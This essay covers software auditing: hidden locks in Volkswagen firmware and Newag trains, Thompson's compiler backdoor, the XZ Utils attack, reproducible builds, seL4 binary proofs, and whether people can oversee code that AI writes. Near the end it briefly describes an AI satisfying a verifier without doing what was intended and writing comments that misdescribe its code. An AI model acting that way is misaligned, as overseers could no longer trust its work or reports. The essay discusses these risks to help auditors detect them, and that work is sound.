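Dragon Sector compared the software from locked trains with that from working ones, which narrowed the search to the parts that differed. Three members, Redford, Q3K and MrTick, presented the results in *Breaking DRM in Polish trains* at a hacker conference in Germany in December 2023. DRM stands for digital rights management, a term for technical locks that restrict what customers can do with a product.

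One lock depended on how long a train had been idle. The train locked permanently if it went more than ten days without travelling at 60 km/h or more for at least three minutes, according to Jakub Stępniewicz (MrTick), quoted in PC Gamer's *They're putting DRM in trains now*. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Say Manufacturer's Repair DRM Killed Train's Power, Broke Compressor* gives a limit of 21 days, so the rule may have varied between trains.

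An idle timer could have an innocent purpose, such as making sure that someone inspects a train before it returns to service. A lock based on location was much harder to explain that way. Kaspersky reports that one train's computer checked its GPS position and would not let the train start if it had spent more than ten days in areas whose coordinates matched several independent repair workshops. Newag's own workshops were also in the code, but the lock did not apply there. Gizmodo reports that Dragon Sector found code aimed at competitors' workshops in two instances.

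The investigators could understand these coordinates without the programmer's names or comments by looking them up on a map. Trying to start the trains was also a good way to test their reading of the code, and Kaspersky reports that the investigators learned how to start them.

Newag denies the accusations. According to Hackaday, it also threatened the hackers with legal action and raised possible safety problems. Dragon Sector told the conference it was "100% certain" of its findings. Its members had gone public after a year in which the authorities made little progress.

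Newag then sued Dragon Sector's experts and a maintenance yard, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych, for copyright infringement. The case opened on August 28, 2024, and the company was demanding almost six million złoty (about €1.4 million), according to an October report, *Newag admits* (rysiek, 2024). Newag also admitted that the hackers had not modified the trains' software.

This admission rules out the possibility that Dragon Sector added the locks. It doesn't establish who wrote or ordered them, and a copyright judgment might not either. Dragon Sector blames Newag, which supplied the trains and stood to gain repair work, but that inference relies on facts from outside the binary.

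### Why these investigations succeeded

In all three cases, something had gone wrong before anyone read the code. Emissions readings didn't make sense, or trains wouldn't start. The investigators could therefore look for code that would cause that behaviour, which is much easier than checking a program for anything suspicious. Dragon Sector could also compare trains that had the problem with trains that didn't.

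The code in the Volkswagen and Newag cases also had to recognise a situation in the outside world. Volkswagen's code needed some description of the standard test to detect it, and Newag's needed the location of a particular workshop to disable a train there. The compiler had to keep this information for the program to work, and investigators could compare it with public records.

Other kinds of misconduct leave less evidence in the program. In the bank example, the list of favoured accounts is in the bank's database, so an analyst who had only the binary would never see it.

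Source code would have helped more in some cases than in others. If Volkswagen's source used the same names as the function sheets, a reviewer would have found a variable about acoustics and still had to work out what the curves were for. Fiat's labels would have led a reviewer directly to the two sets of rules. Bosch's documents gave Contag and colleagues many of the names and explanations that a reader of source code would have had, so their success is little evidence of what someone could have learned from the firmware alone.

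Physical tests were essential, but they had not been enough either. Volkswagen's cars passed the official tests because their software could detect them. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, said in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* that testing cars on rollers is "just not enough anymore". Road measurements can reveal that a car behaves differently outside the lab, and the firmware can show which conditions trigger the change.

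These cases became public because the investigators found something. An analyst who misses a hidden function usually has nothing to publish, and may never learn of the mistake. Successful investigations therefore can't show how often binary audits fail. Volkswagen's test curves first appeared in firmware from May 2007, more than eight years before the EPA's accusation, and the first public technical account of the code came only after the scandal broke. The 518 images that CurveDiff analysed but did not flag could still contain defeat devices of another kind, as the Fiat's did.

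Even the studies of analysts tend to over-represent successes. Votipka and colleagues let people choose which program to demonstrate, and Mantovani and colleagues left out 23 of the 95 people who responded because they did not complete both tests. Burk and colleagues did count failures, and found that 97 of the 188 people who submitted code never produced a perfect match for any program. Matching every instruction is a stricter goal than most audits have, and some people may have lost interest. But the programs averaged only about 65 lines of source code, and participants had the function names, the right compiler and an automatic score for each attempt.

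## When the source code read is not the program that runs

An overseer who has the source code can read the names and comments that investigators of Volkswagen's firmware and Newag's trains lacked. But the overseer still has to confirm that this source, and nothing else, produced the binary in use. A compiler, a build server and a release archive may all come between the source and the binary, and an attacker can add code at any of them.

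### A back door with no source

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made the classic case against relying on source code in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He began with a programmers' puzzle, which is to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source.

He then turned to the C compiler, which is itself written in C, and to the symbol `\v`, which stands for a vertical tab, character number 11. A compiler without a rule for `\v` rejects it, so a programmer must first write the number 11 into the compiler's source and compile it. The programmer can then replace the 11 with `\v`, because the compiler's binary now supplies the number. Each new binary gets the number from the previous one, although the number no longer appears in any source file.

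Compilation usually removes information that the source contains, but a binary can also contain something that the source lacks. Thompson used this to hide a back door. He changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a password that would open any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon have noticed this, so he made a second change, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. Once he had a binary of this compiler, he could delete both changes from the source. Any compiler that the binary built from the clean source would still contain them, and the login program would have a back door with "no trace in source anywhere".

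*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) reports that Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs and nobody detected it. He had also altered the disassembler to hide the extra code. According to thaliaarchi's notes *Trusting Trust*, however, someone noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, and accidentally removed the back door while fixing the fault.

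Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. He showed that someone can read every line of a program and of its compiler, find nothing wrong, recompile both and still get a back door. A reader with a disassembler that has not been tampered with could still find the back door, because its instructions are in the binary. But his argument is not a reason to prefer reading binaries to reading source, because an attacker could also have altered the tools used to read a binary.

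The trick can also fail, because the compiler has to recognise the login program and its own source, and a programmer who rewrites either may unknowingly prevent this. Wheeler points out that an attacker can reduce this risk by adding several patterns for the compiler to match. He also cites a real attack on compilers, the Win32.Induc virus, which researchers found in 2009. It modified copies of the Delphi compiler so that they infected every program they compiled.

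### Checking one compiler with another

Recompiling a suspect compiler with itself proves little, because a corrupted compiler reproduces its own corruption. Compiling its source with a second compiler and comparing the two binaries doesn't work either, because different compilers choose different instructions for the same source. Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, avoids this problem by compiling twice. Henry Spencer suggested the idea in a short online post in 1998, and Wheeler worked out its assumptions, proved that it works and tested it.

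Call the suspect compiler A, its published source *s*, and a second, independent compiler T. In the simplest case, A's suppliers built it by having it compile its own source. The tester then does the following:

1. Compile *s* with A. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, the tester has not reproduced the conditions under which the suppliers built A, and needs to find out what differs.
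2. Compile *s* with T. The result, A₁, has different bytes from A, but it should behave in the way *s* specifies.
3. Compile *s* again, this time with A₁. Call the result A₂.
4. Compare A₂ with A, byte by byte.

If A faithfully implements *s*, A and A₁ are two versions of the same program. They have different instructions but should give the same output for the same input. Given *s*, A produces A, as the first step showed, and A₁ produces A₂, so A₂ should be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's changes and T does not, A₁ will not contain them either. It will produce an A₂ without them, which will not match A.

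If some other compiler built A, the tester uses that compiler's source in the second step instead of *s*.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions. T must not contain anything that would corrupt this compilation, although it can be slow, or even malicious in ways that don't affect the result. T must also interpret the language features in *s* as its programmers intended. The compiler that *s* describes must always give the same output for the same input. Finally, the tester must have the right files and a trustworthy way to compare them. A match then shows that A corresponds to *s*, but someone still has to read *s* to find out whether it contains a back door.

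Wheeler tested the method on two small compilers for the language Lisp, one honest and one that another researcher had deliberately corrupted. Both passed the first step. In the second comparison, the honest compiler matched but the corrupted one did not. The differences included code for dealing with a login program, and no compiler should contain such code.

A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. When Wheeler tested tcc, a small C compiler, the files differed because tcc had a bug in how it handled some numbers and because it left two unused bytes unset. After he worked around both problems, the files matched. He also applied the method successfully to the C compiler in GCC 3.0.4, with Intel's compiler as T. He had hoped to check the copy of GCC that came with Fedora Linux, but Fedora had not kept enough information for anyone to rebuild the same file easily.

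People who trust T might still not use it for everything, because it is too slow or lacks features they need. Using only T would also make them depend on one compiler, whereas an attacker must corrupt both compilers to defeat the comparison. Repeating the test with other compilers in place of T makes the attack harder still.

### The back door in XZ Utils

On March 29, 2024, the software engineer Andres Freund reported a back door in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he wrote that remote logins had been using a lot of processor time on computers running a development version of Debian, a widely used edition of Linux, and that a tool that checks programs for memory errors had given warnings. He traced the problem to the XZ project's own releases, after first suspecting that someone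 had tampered with Debian's copy.

XZ is free software, so anyone could have read its source, but the harmful material was in places that reviewers did not normally read. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) reports that most of it was in the project's public repository, where nothing looked wrong. Freund found that another part was only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that XZ's developers offered for download. The first affected release came out in late February, about a month before his report.

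Public source code did not protect users from this attack, because nobody had checked everything that went into the build. Freund noticed a symptom in the running program before he looked for the cause. A back door that used less processor time might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Wheeler describes an older case in which access to source code seems to have led to the discovery of a backdoor. Around 1994 a developer at the software company Borland added an account with a fixed password to its InterBase database. The account gave complete control over the database, and users could not remove it by normal means. It stayed in the product for about six years while Borland sold InterBase as closed software. Borland released the source in July 2000, and outside developers found the account within six months.

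The source code showed what the code did, but not why someone had written it. Jim Starkey, who had launched InterBase but left before the account appeared, thought the developer had added it so that one part of the database could communicate with another. Wheeler thought it had the hallmarks of a malicious back door.

### What a matching rebuild proves

Reproducible builds, which give everyone who compiles the same source in the same way an identical file, let outsiders check the step from source to binary. "In the same way" covers several things that programmers normally ignore:

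- **Compiler:** The version and settings must match, because a newer version may choose different instructions, as LLVM now does for division by 7.
- **Time:** Some build tools write the current date and time into the file. Developers have to remove this or agree on a fixed value.
- **Paths:** Wheeler's copy of GCC contained the name of the directory in which he had built it, `/home/dwheeler/thesis/work`. A rebuild in any other directory would have produced a different file.
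- **Leftover data:** If a program saves memory that it never set, as tcc did, the file may contain whatever happened to be there.

Debian stores details of each build, including tool versions, in `.buildinfo` files. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) compares these files with a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components.

People who rebuild a program usually compare hashes instead of whole files. A hash is a short value that a formula computes from every byte of a file. Changing one byte almost certainly changes the hash, and if the formula is sound, nobody can find a different file with the same hash. If an independent rebuild has the same hash as the supplier's binary, the supplier's build server added nothing that the rebuilder's machine did not also add. The Reproducible Builds project (2026) wants several outside parties to rebuild each program so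 that they can agree on whether someone has compromised a build.

A matching hash does not show that the source is harmless. Anyone who rebuilt XZ from the compromised archive with the same tools and settings should have got the same compromised binary, with a matching hash. A match also does not rule out Thompson's attack, because a corrupted compiler would add the same back door on every machine that used it. A mismatch may come from a harmless difference, such as a date, so someone has to examine the differences before accusing anyone.

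Debian distributes each program or library as a package. Borisov (2026), in *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*, reports that packages must now be reproducible before they can enter "testing", the collection from which Debian's developers prepare the next release, Debian 14.

Debian's developers can test whether a package is reproducible by building it twice themselves, but this does not check the file that users download. A newer service, reproduce.debian.net, checks that file by monitoring Debian's official collection and trying to rebuild the packages in it, as Reproducible Builds described in February 2026. In June, Reproducible Builds drew attention to a demonstration of repro-threshold, a tool that can make a Debian system install only reproducible packages. Users could then benefit from the rebuilds without comparing hashes themselves. By January, Flathub, an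 app store for Linux, had also begun to check whether its builds were reproducible, according to Reproducible Builds.

### Proving that a binary implements its source

Reproducible builds still rely on the compiler. A mathematical proof about the finished binary can remove that reliance. Researchers have produced such a proof for most of seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and keeps programs apart.

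Earlier researchers had proved that the C code of the seL4 kernel does what a formal specification requires. The proof covered about 9,500 lines of C and was itself more than 200,000 lines long. But it applied to the source code, and compilers can have bugs. One study had found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 C compilers. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) extended the proof to the 11,736 instructions that an ordinary version of GCC had produced for an ARM processor.

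Their method compares the source and the binary function by function:

1. One set of tools translates each C function into a graph of simple operations, such as adding two numbers or reading from memory.
2. A decompiler translates the machine code for that function into the same kind of graph. Unlike Ghidra or Hex-Rays, this decompiler also proves that each translation is correct, according to a detailed formal model of the processor.
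3. An automatic solver searches for any starting values that would make the two graphs give different results. If it can prove that there are none, the machine code implements the C function.

In the login check, the compiler turned "less than 5" into "at most 4". The solver would look for a number of failed logins that meets only one of these conditions, and would prove that none exists. If a corrupted compiler had added "or the account's identity number is 7012", the solver would immediately find a case where the source and the machine code give different results, such as account 7012 with nine failed logins. It would not need to know how the compiler works.

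Loops need more work, because the solver can't try every possible number of repetitions. The tool looks for corresponding points in the C loop and the machine-code loop, then proves by induction that the two loops keep matching at those points.

Sewell and colleagues tried the method at two optimisation levels:

| | Lower optimisation (`-O1`) | Ordinary optimisation (`-O2`) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of functions | 260 | 225 |
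| Proved to match | 234 | 145 |
| Proof failed | 0 | 18 |
| Tool could not attempt a full proof | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the proofs | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

In most of the 18 failures, GCC had rearranged a loop so much that the tool could not find corresponding points, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that GCC made a mistake. The functions in the next row mainly contained operations that control the hardware directly, which the original proof had also left out. The more complete proof requires the lower optimisation level, which makes seL4 15% to 20% slower on some tasks.

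The researchers found no genuine compiler errors in this version of seL4. Its developers had run into some earlier and worked around them.

Anyone who relies on the proof still has to trust the model of the processor, the proof tools and the step that loads the binary into memory. The proof applies to one particular binary, so someone also has to keep it up to date. microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021), a blog post from the project, announced a similar proof for 64-bit RISC-V processors. But Spinale's *A Deep Dive into seL4’s Binary Verification Story* (2025) listed changes in seL4 and GCC that the proof tool did not yet handle. Spinale was working on a new version of the tool, which could already check proofs but could not yet find all the information about loops that the proofs need.

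### Code that the compiler adds to aircraft software

Few programs have a proof like seL4's, and aviation has a less demanding rule that relies on tests. DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, reserves Level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Developers have to test such software against its requirements and then check which parts of the code the tests exercised. They can make this check on the source, but a compiler may have added code that does not appear there. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for this kind of testing, quotes the standard's rule for Level A: if "a compiler, linker, or other means generates additional code" that nobody can trace directly to the source, developers have to verify that code as well.

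An example appears in AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* (2016), a 545-page analysis of one compiler for Ada, a language common in aircraft. In the source, a single line moves the digits of an eight-bit number to the left by a chosen number of places:

```ada
Sl8 : U8 := Shift_Left (X8, Amount);
```

The line of source shifts an eight-bit number without branching, but the compiler adds a branch. Shifting by more than seven places would push out every original bit, so the compiled program compares the shift amount with 7 and jumps to separate code if it is larger. A test that shifts by three places runs the whole line of source but never runs that separate code.

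AdaCore treats machine code as directly traceable to the source if the two have the same structure, so its analysts looked especially for unexpected jumps and calls. When they found some, they wrote down what the added code was supposed to do, then designed and ran tests to check that it did. They also checked by hand that they understood each added instruction and could link it to a test.

This approach follows CAST-12, a 2002 paper by aviation regulators from several continents on how developers could meet the rule. LDRA, another supplier of testing tools, calls the paper "now defunct", but DO-178C still contains the rule.

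AdaCore's analysts examined samples of Ada code instead of a finished aircraft program. Developers who use the same compiler version, processor and settings can therefore reuse the results, but a change to any of these could invalidate them. The method also assumes that the compiler treats similar code in similar ways. That is reasonable for a compiler that nobody has tampered with, but one with Thompson's changes would translate every sample normally and add its back door only to its target program.

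### Where each check would find a back door

Suppose that someone wants to add a back door to the bank's withdrawal program. Which check could reveal it depends on where they put it:

| Where the back door enters | What would still look normal | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The source in the repository | Every rebuild, and a proof that the binary implements the source | Reading the source |
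| Only the release archive | The repository, and a rebuild from the archive | Comparing the archive with the repository |
| The supplier's build server | The repository and the archive | A rebuild on another machine |
| The compiler that everyone uses | All the bank's source, and every rebuild with that compiler | Diverse double-compiling of the compiler, or a proof about the bank's binary |
| The copy on one of the bank's machines | The source and the published binary | Comparing that copy's hash with the published one |

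In principle, someone who read the binary on the bank's own machine could find the back door in all five cases, but would face all the difficulties of reading decompiled code.

Reading the source shows an overseer what the programmers wrote, but approving the program also requires evidence that the binary matches the source. Rebuilds, diverse double-compiling and proofs like seL4's can provide that evidence. If nobody has read the source, a match does not rule out a back door, because any back door in the source would also be in the binary.

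## Auditing programs that AI systems write

Matching a binary to its source helps an overseer only if the source exists and somebody reads it. AI systems write code faster than people can review it, and some people in the industry want them to stop producing source code.

The engineering blog es617 describes three degrees of control that people can keep over AI-written programs:

- **Reviewed source:** AI writes source code, and a person reads each change before accepting it.
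- **Unreviewed source:** AI writes and releases source code that nobody has read, but someone can still read it later.
- **No source:** AI writes the binary directly, so there is never any source to read.

A team that stops reviewing code can start again later. But if it also gives up source code, es617 argues, it loses the text people have relied on to trust software for fifty years.

### The proposal to skip source code

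The best-known version of the proposal comes from Elon Musk, who said, "The AI just creates the binary directly" (Moadel, 2026, *Elon Musk*), and expected this to happen by the end of 2026. The newsletter engrlog, in *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error* (2026), cites Reuters for the detail that he said this at a staff meeting at his company xAI. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) dates such a meeting to February 11.

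By early December the prediction had not come true. AI was writing more code than ever, but it was source code, including more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) reported that month that xAI had launched its own coding agent, Grok Build. Musk still held to the idea in August, when he called getting rid of source code the next step, according to Sina Finance's *马斯克：源代码即将变得和汇编语言一样* (2026) ("Musk: source code is about to become like assembly language").

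The comparison with assembly is the best argument for the proposal. Programmers once wrote machine code by hand, then assembly, and now hardly any look at either. es617 points out that nobody reads what GCC produces for every function, so people already trust machines to write the code that runs. If one AI system writes a program and another maintains it, people may never read the names, comments and layout, which take time to produce.

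Musk also claimed that AI could make binaries much more efficient than any compiler can. In *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) give a more technical reason to hope so, which is that a model that generates assembly directly could use the information a compiler loses at each stage. To support a new processor, engineers now have to write a new part of the compiler, but they might instead be able to give the model a description of the processor's instructions.

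Supporters can also point to software that people trust because of thorough testing. Willison (2026) quotes Paul Dix on a million-line program that AI wrote and then refined over a couple of months, and that now runs on millions of developers' machines. Dix gives much of the credit to a verification system. The AI was translating an existing program into another language, so it could check that both versions behaved the same way. Few new programs have an original to compare with, and the translated program still has source code.

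### What people would lose

Suppose a company lowers its limit on failed logins from five to three. One line of the source code changes, and version-control software shows the old line beside the new one, along with who changed it and usually why. In the compiled login function, one byte changes from `04` to `02`.

engrlog claims that nobody can meaningfully compare two binaries. That goes too far, since a simple tool would find the changed byte, and Dragon Sector learned a lot by comparing the software of locked and working trains. But the comparison is easy only because the same compiler, with the same settings, translates the unchanged code in the same way each time. A language model asked for a new version might choose different registers or put the functions in a different order, and then almost every byte could differ. The model could avoid this by patching the old binary, although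 inserting even one instruction can move all the code after it.

Loukides raised this problem in *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* (2024), two years before Musk's prediction. He quotes the programmer Kevlin Henney, who calls high-level languages a "repository of determinism". There has to be a definitive statement of what the program does, and it must mean the same thing every time. A prompt can't be that statement, because a model may write a completely different program after a small change to the prompt or an update to the model, even with the randomness in its output turned off.

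The comparison with assembly also fails here. People could stop reading assembly because they had source code, which was better to read and which a compiler turned into machine code by fixed rules. An AI system that writes binaries directly would leave them with a request in English and a binary, and no fixed rules connecting the two.

The other losses are more practical:

- **Testing in parts:** A programmer can test the bank's withdrawal check separately, because the source states what kind of data the function takes. A tester with only the binary has to work that out first.
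- **Finding faults:** When a program crashes, debug information can lead a developer to the line responsible. Without source code, the developer gets an address in memory.
- **Moving to another processor:** An AI system would have to write a separate binary for each kind of processor, and an auditor would have to examine each one, with no assurance that they behave alike.

Cost, rather than ease of auditing, may decide whether AI systems write source code or machine code. engrlog quotes Glauber Costa, founder of the database company Turso, who argues that compiling uses only processor time, which is much cheaper than having a model generate the same output. At the prices engrlog gives for Claude Opus 4.6, a million tokens of output cost $25, while compiling the whole Linux kernel costs less than a dollar. An AI that writes source code also uses tokens, so the fair comparison is between the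 length of the source and the length of the binary. In tests by Doria and colleagues, disassembly took up about twice as much space as pseudocode, which suggests that the source would usually be shorter. Costa adds that an AI that became better at compiling than today's compilers would write a better compiler and use that.

Some critics doubt that source code can disappear. The consultancy Thoughtworks argues that a prompt for a complex system has to cover validation rules, error handling, timing and regulations, and that once it is free of ambiguity it has become source code. This is persuasive for details that matter to the user. But a specification can say that an account locks after three failed logins without saying how the program counts them, and a reviewer might prefer to read only the rule. AI Alliance's *Can We Eliminate Source Code?* draws on the same idea when it suggests that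 AI could one day replace plain text with a richer representation of a program. An overseer would still have something to read under that plan, but not under Musk's.

People and AI agents can both read binaries, so auditing would still be possible without source code, and critics who say otherwise are exaggerating. The danger is that every routine review would turn into the kind of investigation that Volkswagen's firmware required, usually without the function sheets. GRYOnline.pl's *„Pozbyć się kodu źródłowego” to według Elona Muska kolejny krok AI* reports a broader fear among people online, that they would lose the knowledge of how programs work and with it any control over AI.

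### Language models as compilers

Zhang and colleagues tested a more modest version of the idea. They gave language models 20 short C routines from fields such as linear algebra, image processing and audio, and asked for assembly. An ordinary assembler then turned the assembly into machine code. They ran the resulting programs and compared them with versions built by GCC and Clang.

They compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B on x86, and Claude did best. In a further test on three kinds of processor, 27.85% of Claude's attempts worked on x86, 32.30% on RISC-V and 35.02% on ARM. The researchers think x86 was harder because its instructions are more complicated. These are the errors that they counted across the four models:

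| Error | When it appeared | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty instruction | Before the program could run | 7,269 |
| Name defined twice | Before the program could run | 2,556 |
| Unrecognised character | Before the program could run | 2,135 |
| Misused register | Before the program could run | 2,052 |
| Expression without a fixed value | Before the program could run | 1,880 |
| Reference to something undefined | Before the program could run | 267 |
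| Access to forbidden memory | While running | 1,156 |
| Wrong result | While running | 622 |
| Illegal instruction | While running | 438 |

The build tools caught about 88% of the errors before the program could run. Only the 622 wrong results would have reached a user unnoticed. A model that wrote machine code directly would lose most of this protection. On x86, most byte sequences decode to valid instructions, so a mistake that an assembler would have caught may instead produce a program that runs and does the wrong thing.

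The success rates are a poor guide to current models, since all four models tested date from 2024. Even then, OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, did 5 percentage points better than GPT-4o, and prompts that warned of common errors added 2.3 points on average. The models that now solve most of SRE-Bench understand machine code far better than these did, although that benchmark tests reading machine code, not writing it. The experiment was also easier than Musk's proposal because the models had the C source, which let the researchers check every result against a real compiler's. With only an English description, the researchers would have had nothing to compile for comparison.

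More recent research has mostly kept the compiler. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys 159 studies of language models and compilers. In the safest designs, the model only chooses among options that the compiler already offers, such as which optimisations to apply and in what order. Any valid choice gives a valid program, but the model can't invent anything new. In more ambitious designs, the model rewrites the code itself, and something else has to check the result. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues consider correctness and scale the main unsolved problems, and hybrids of models and conventional compilers the most promising approach.

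Engrlog describes two hybrid systems. VecTrans has a model rewrite source code so that an ordinary compiler can speed it up more easily, and the programs ran 1.77 times as fast on average. LLM-Vectorizer has a model write code that handles several numbers at once, then uses the tool Alive2 to prove that the new version is correct. Researchers also use models to translate C into CUDA, the language for Nvidia's graphics processors, to make programs faster. In each case the model works on source code that a person could read, so much of the speed that Musk hopes for may be available without giving up readable source code.

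### Do people read the source that AI writes?

Experienced programmers do read AI-written source, at least in code they know well, so dropping it would take away something they use. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 professionals work with AI agents on tasks of their own. Nine of them, all working within their own expertise, carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three working on something unfamiliar did not necessarily read the code but closely watched the agent's decisions and the program's output, and the last wrote the code himself. People may be more careful with researchers watching, but 99 developers also said in a survey that they changed an agent's code about half the time.

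Other users practise what the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named "vibe coding". They describe what they want and check the result by running it, without reading the code (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and Lazzari, *Vibe Coding*, 2026). *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), which collected 518 first-hand accounts, found that many of these users skip testing or hand the checking back to the AI. People without training tend to assume that code is correct if it runs, according to research cited in *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), but a program with a back door also runs.

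*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader count, drawn from pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks). The first column of figures covers all the AI-written pull requests in the study. The other two cover only projects with pull requests from both AI agents and people.

| | AI-written, all projects | AI-written, shared projects | Human-written, shared projects |
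|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI reviewers | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one human reviewer | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Human comments that gave orders to an AI agent | 28.4% | 25.9% | 1.6% |

The other two columns suggest that review rates depend more on the project than on the author, so the first column is less alarming than it looks. In projects with both AI-written and human-written changes, people reviewed the two about equally often, less than a third of the time. Their comments differed, however. About a quarter of those on AI-written changes told an agent to do something, such as fix a failed test. The rest include brief approvals as well as real criticism, so even 30% overstates how often someone examined the code, although a person can also read a change without leaving a record.

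*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked the changes that software projects accepted over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the accepted AI-written changes had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. However, for 40.1% of the AI-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Whether AI-written code gets more or less independent review than human-written code therefore depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

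Reviewing more code does not necessarily mean reading it more closely. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests over about seven months in 2025. They compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second half, and also sorted all the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience.

| Measure | Early | Late |
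|---|---|---|
| Approved, first and second half | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Approved, least and most experienced tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Comments on specific lines per review, same tenths | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median time before a review, first and second half | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Approval of human-written changes in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think that habit and a growing workload explain the pattern best. But they did not measure the code's quality, and more approvals and fewer comments would be reasonable if the agents were improving. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up on overlapping data, again found that approval rose with experience. Its researchers had expected reviewers to put less effort into their language if they were approving without reading, but they did not find that drop.

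These results can all be true, because Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone looked at a change, while Yu and colleagues measured what regular reviewers did when they looked. Projects may have started to require a human reviewer while reviewers became quicker to approve.

Reviewing AI-written code seems to take more effort than reviewing human-written code when people take the review seriously. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code. Michels and colleagues cite team records in which code review time rose by 441%. That figure may include time spent waiting, which would fit the delays that Yu and colleagues recorded, so it doesn't show that reading time rose that much.

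Maintenance gives people another chance to notice a problem, but they may get fewer such chances with AI-written code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) describes a study by Rahman and Shihab in which programmers changed AI-written code less often than human-written code, and a larger share of their changes to it were corrections.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review now limits the company's output. Moadel reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers still spent the same total time on review, they would spend about an eighth as long on each line. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that a Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change at Anthropic.

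Much AI-written source therefore goes unread or gets only a glance. This only slightly weakens the case for producing it, because nobody knows in advance which part of a program will need investigating. The secret account in InterBase, for example, came to light only after Borland released the source. An overseer can audit unread source later, but only if someone has kept the exact version that went into the binary. Without the source, an overseer can still audit the binary, but more slowly and with less certainty.

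### What an auditor can ask for

Source code is one of several things that an auditor can ask a supplier for, and each answers a different question.

| Item | Question it helps to answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | What will the program do? | It may not be the source of this binary |
| Comments | What is each part supposed to be for? | They may not match the code |
| Specification | What should the program do? | It may leave out the case that matters |
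| Tests | Does the program behave correctly in these cases? | They show little about other cases |
| Build recipe | Did this source produce this binary? | Harmful source can also produce a matching binary |
| Debug information | Which line and variable does this instruction belong to? | It is much less useful without the source |
| Proof | Does the program meet its specification in every case? | It depends on the specification and on the proof's assumptions |
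| Generation log | Which model wrote this, and what did someone ask for? | The supplier could alter it |

es617 proposes recording what a model generated, from which prompt and with which version of the model. This kind of record is new with AI, because an AI system's instructions are often written down, while a human programmer's intentions mostly are not. An auditor who found the request "let staff overdraw" beside the bank's withdrawal check would have evidence of purpose that no binary contains. The record would not explain anything the model did without being instructed to.

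Comments need more caution when an AI system writes them. A human programmer's comment usually becomes wrong when someone changes the code without updating it, but a model can write a wrong comment along with the code, for instance by describing what the user asked for when the code does something else. Duma and colleagues mention a study by Gong and others of AI-written pull requests whose descriptions did not match the changes. Projects accepted these less often and took longer to merge them, which suggests that reviewers noticed at least some of the mismatches. An auditor can look for such mismatches by giving a second reader the code with its comments removed and its names replaced, then comparing that reader's account with the original comments.

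This check finds only disagreements, and an AI system that has misunderstood its task may still be consistent. Suppose a company's policy is to lock accounts after three failed logins, but it asks the model only to lock them after "too many". The model sets the limit to five, writes a comment giving five as the policy, and adds a test that the account locks after the fifth failure. The source, comment and test agree, but all three are wrong. A human programmer can make the same mistake, but companies often have someone else write the tests. An AI agent can produce everything in a few minutes with no one else involved. At least one item on the list, preferably the specification, should therefore come from people who know what the program is for.

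Tests and proofs have a related weakness. es617 warns that an AI might learn to satisfy a verifier without doing what people intended, and that the software enforcing the rules can have flaws. An auditor can make tests harder to game by keeping some of them secret from the AI that writes the program.

Under Musk's proposal the auditor could still ask for a specification, tests of the whole program and a generation log. A proof would be possible in principle, but it would have to connect the specification to the machine code directly, without the C code that came between them in the seL4 proofs. There would be no build to repeat, so the auditor could at best rerun the same model with the same prompt and settings, if the supplier still had that model and its output was repeatable.

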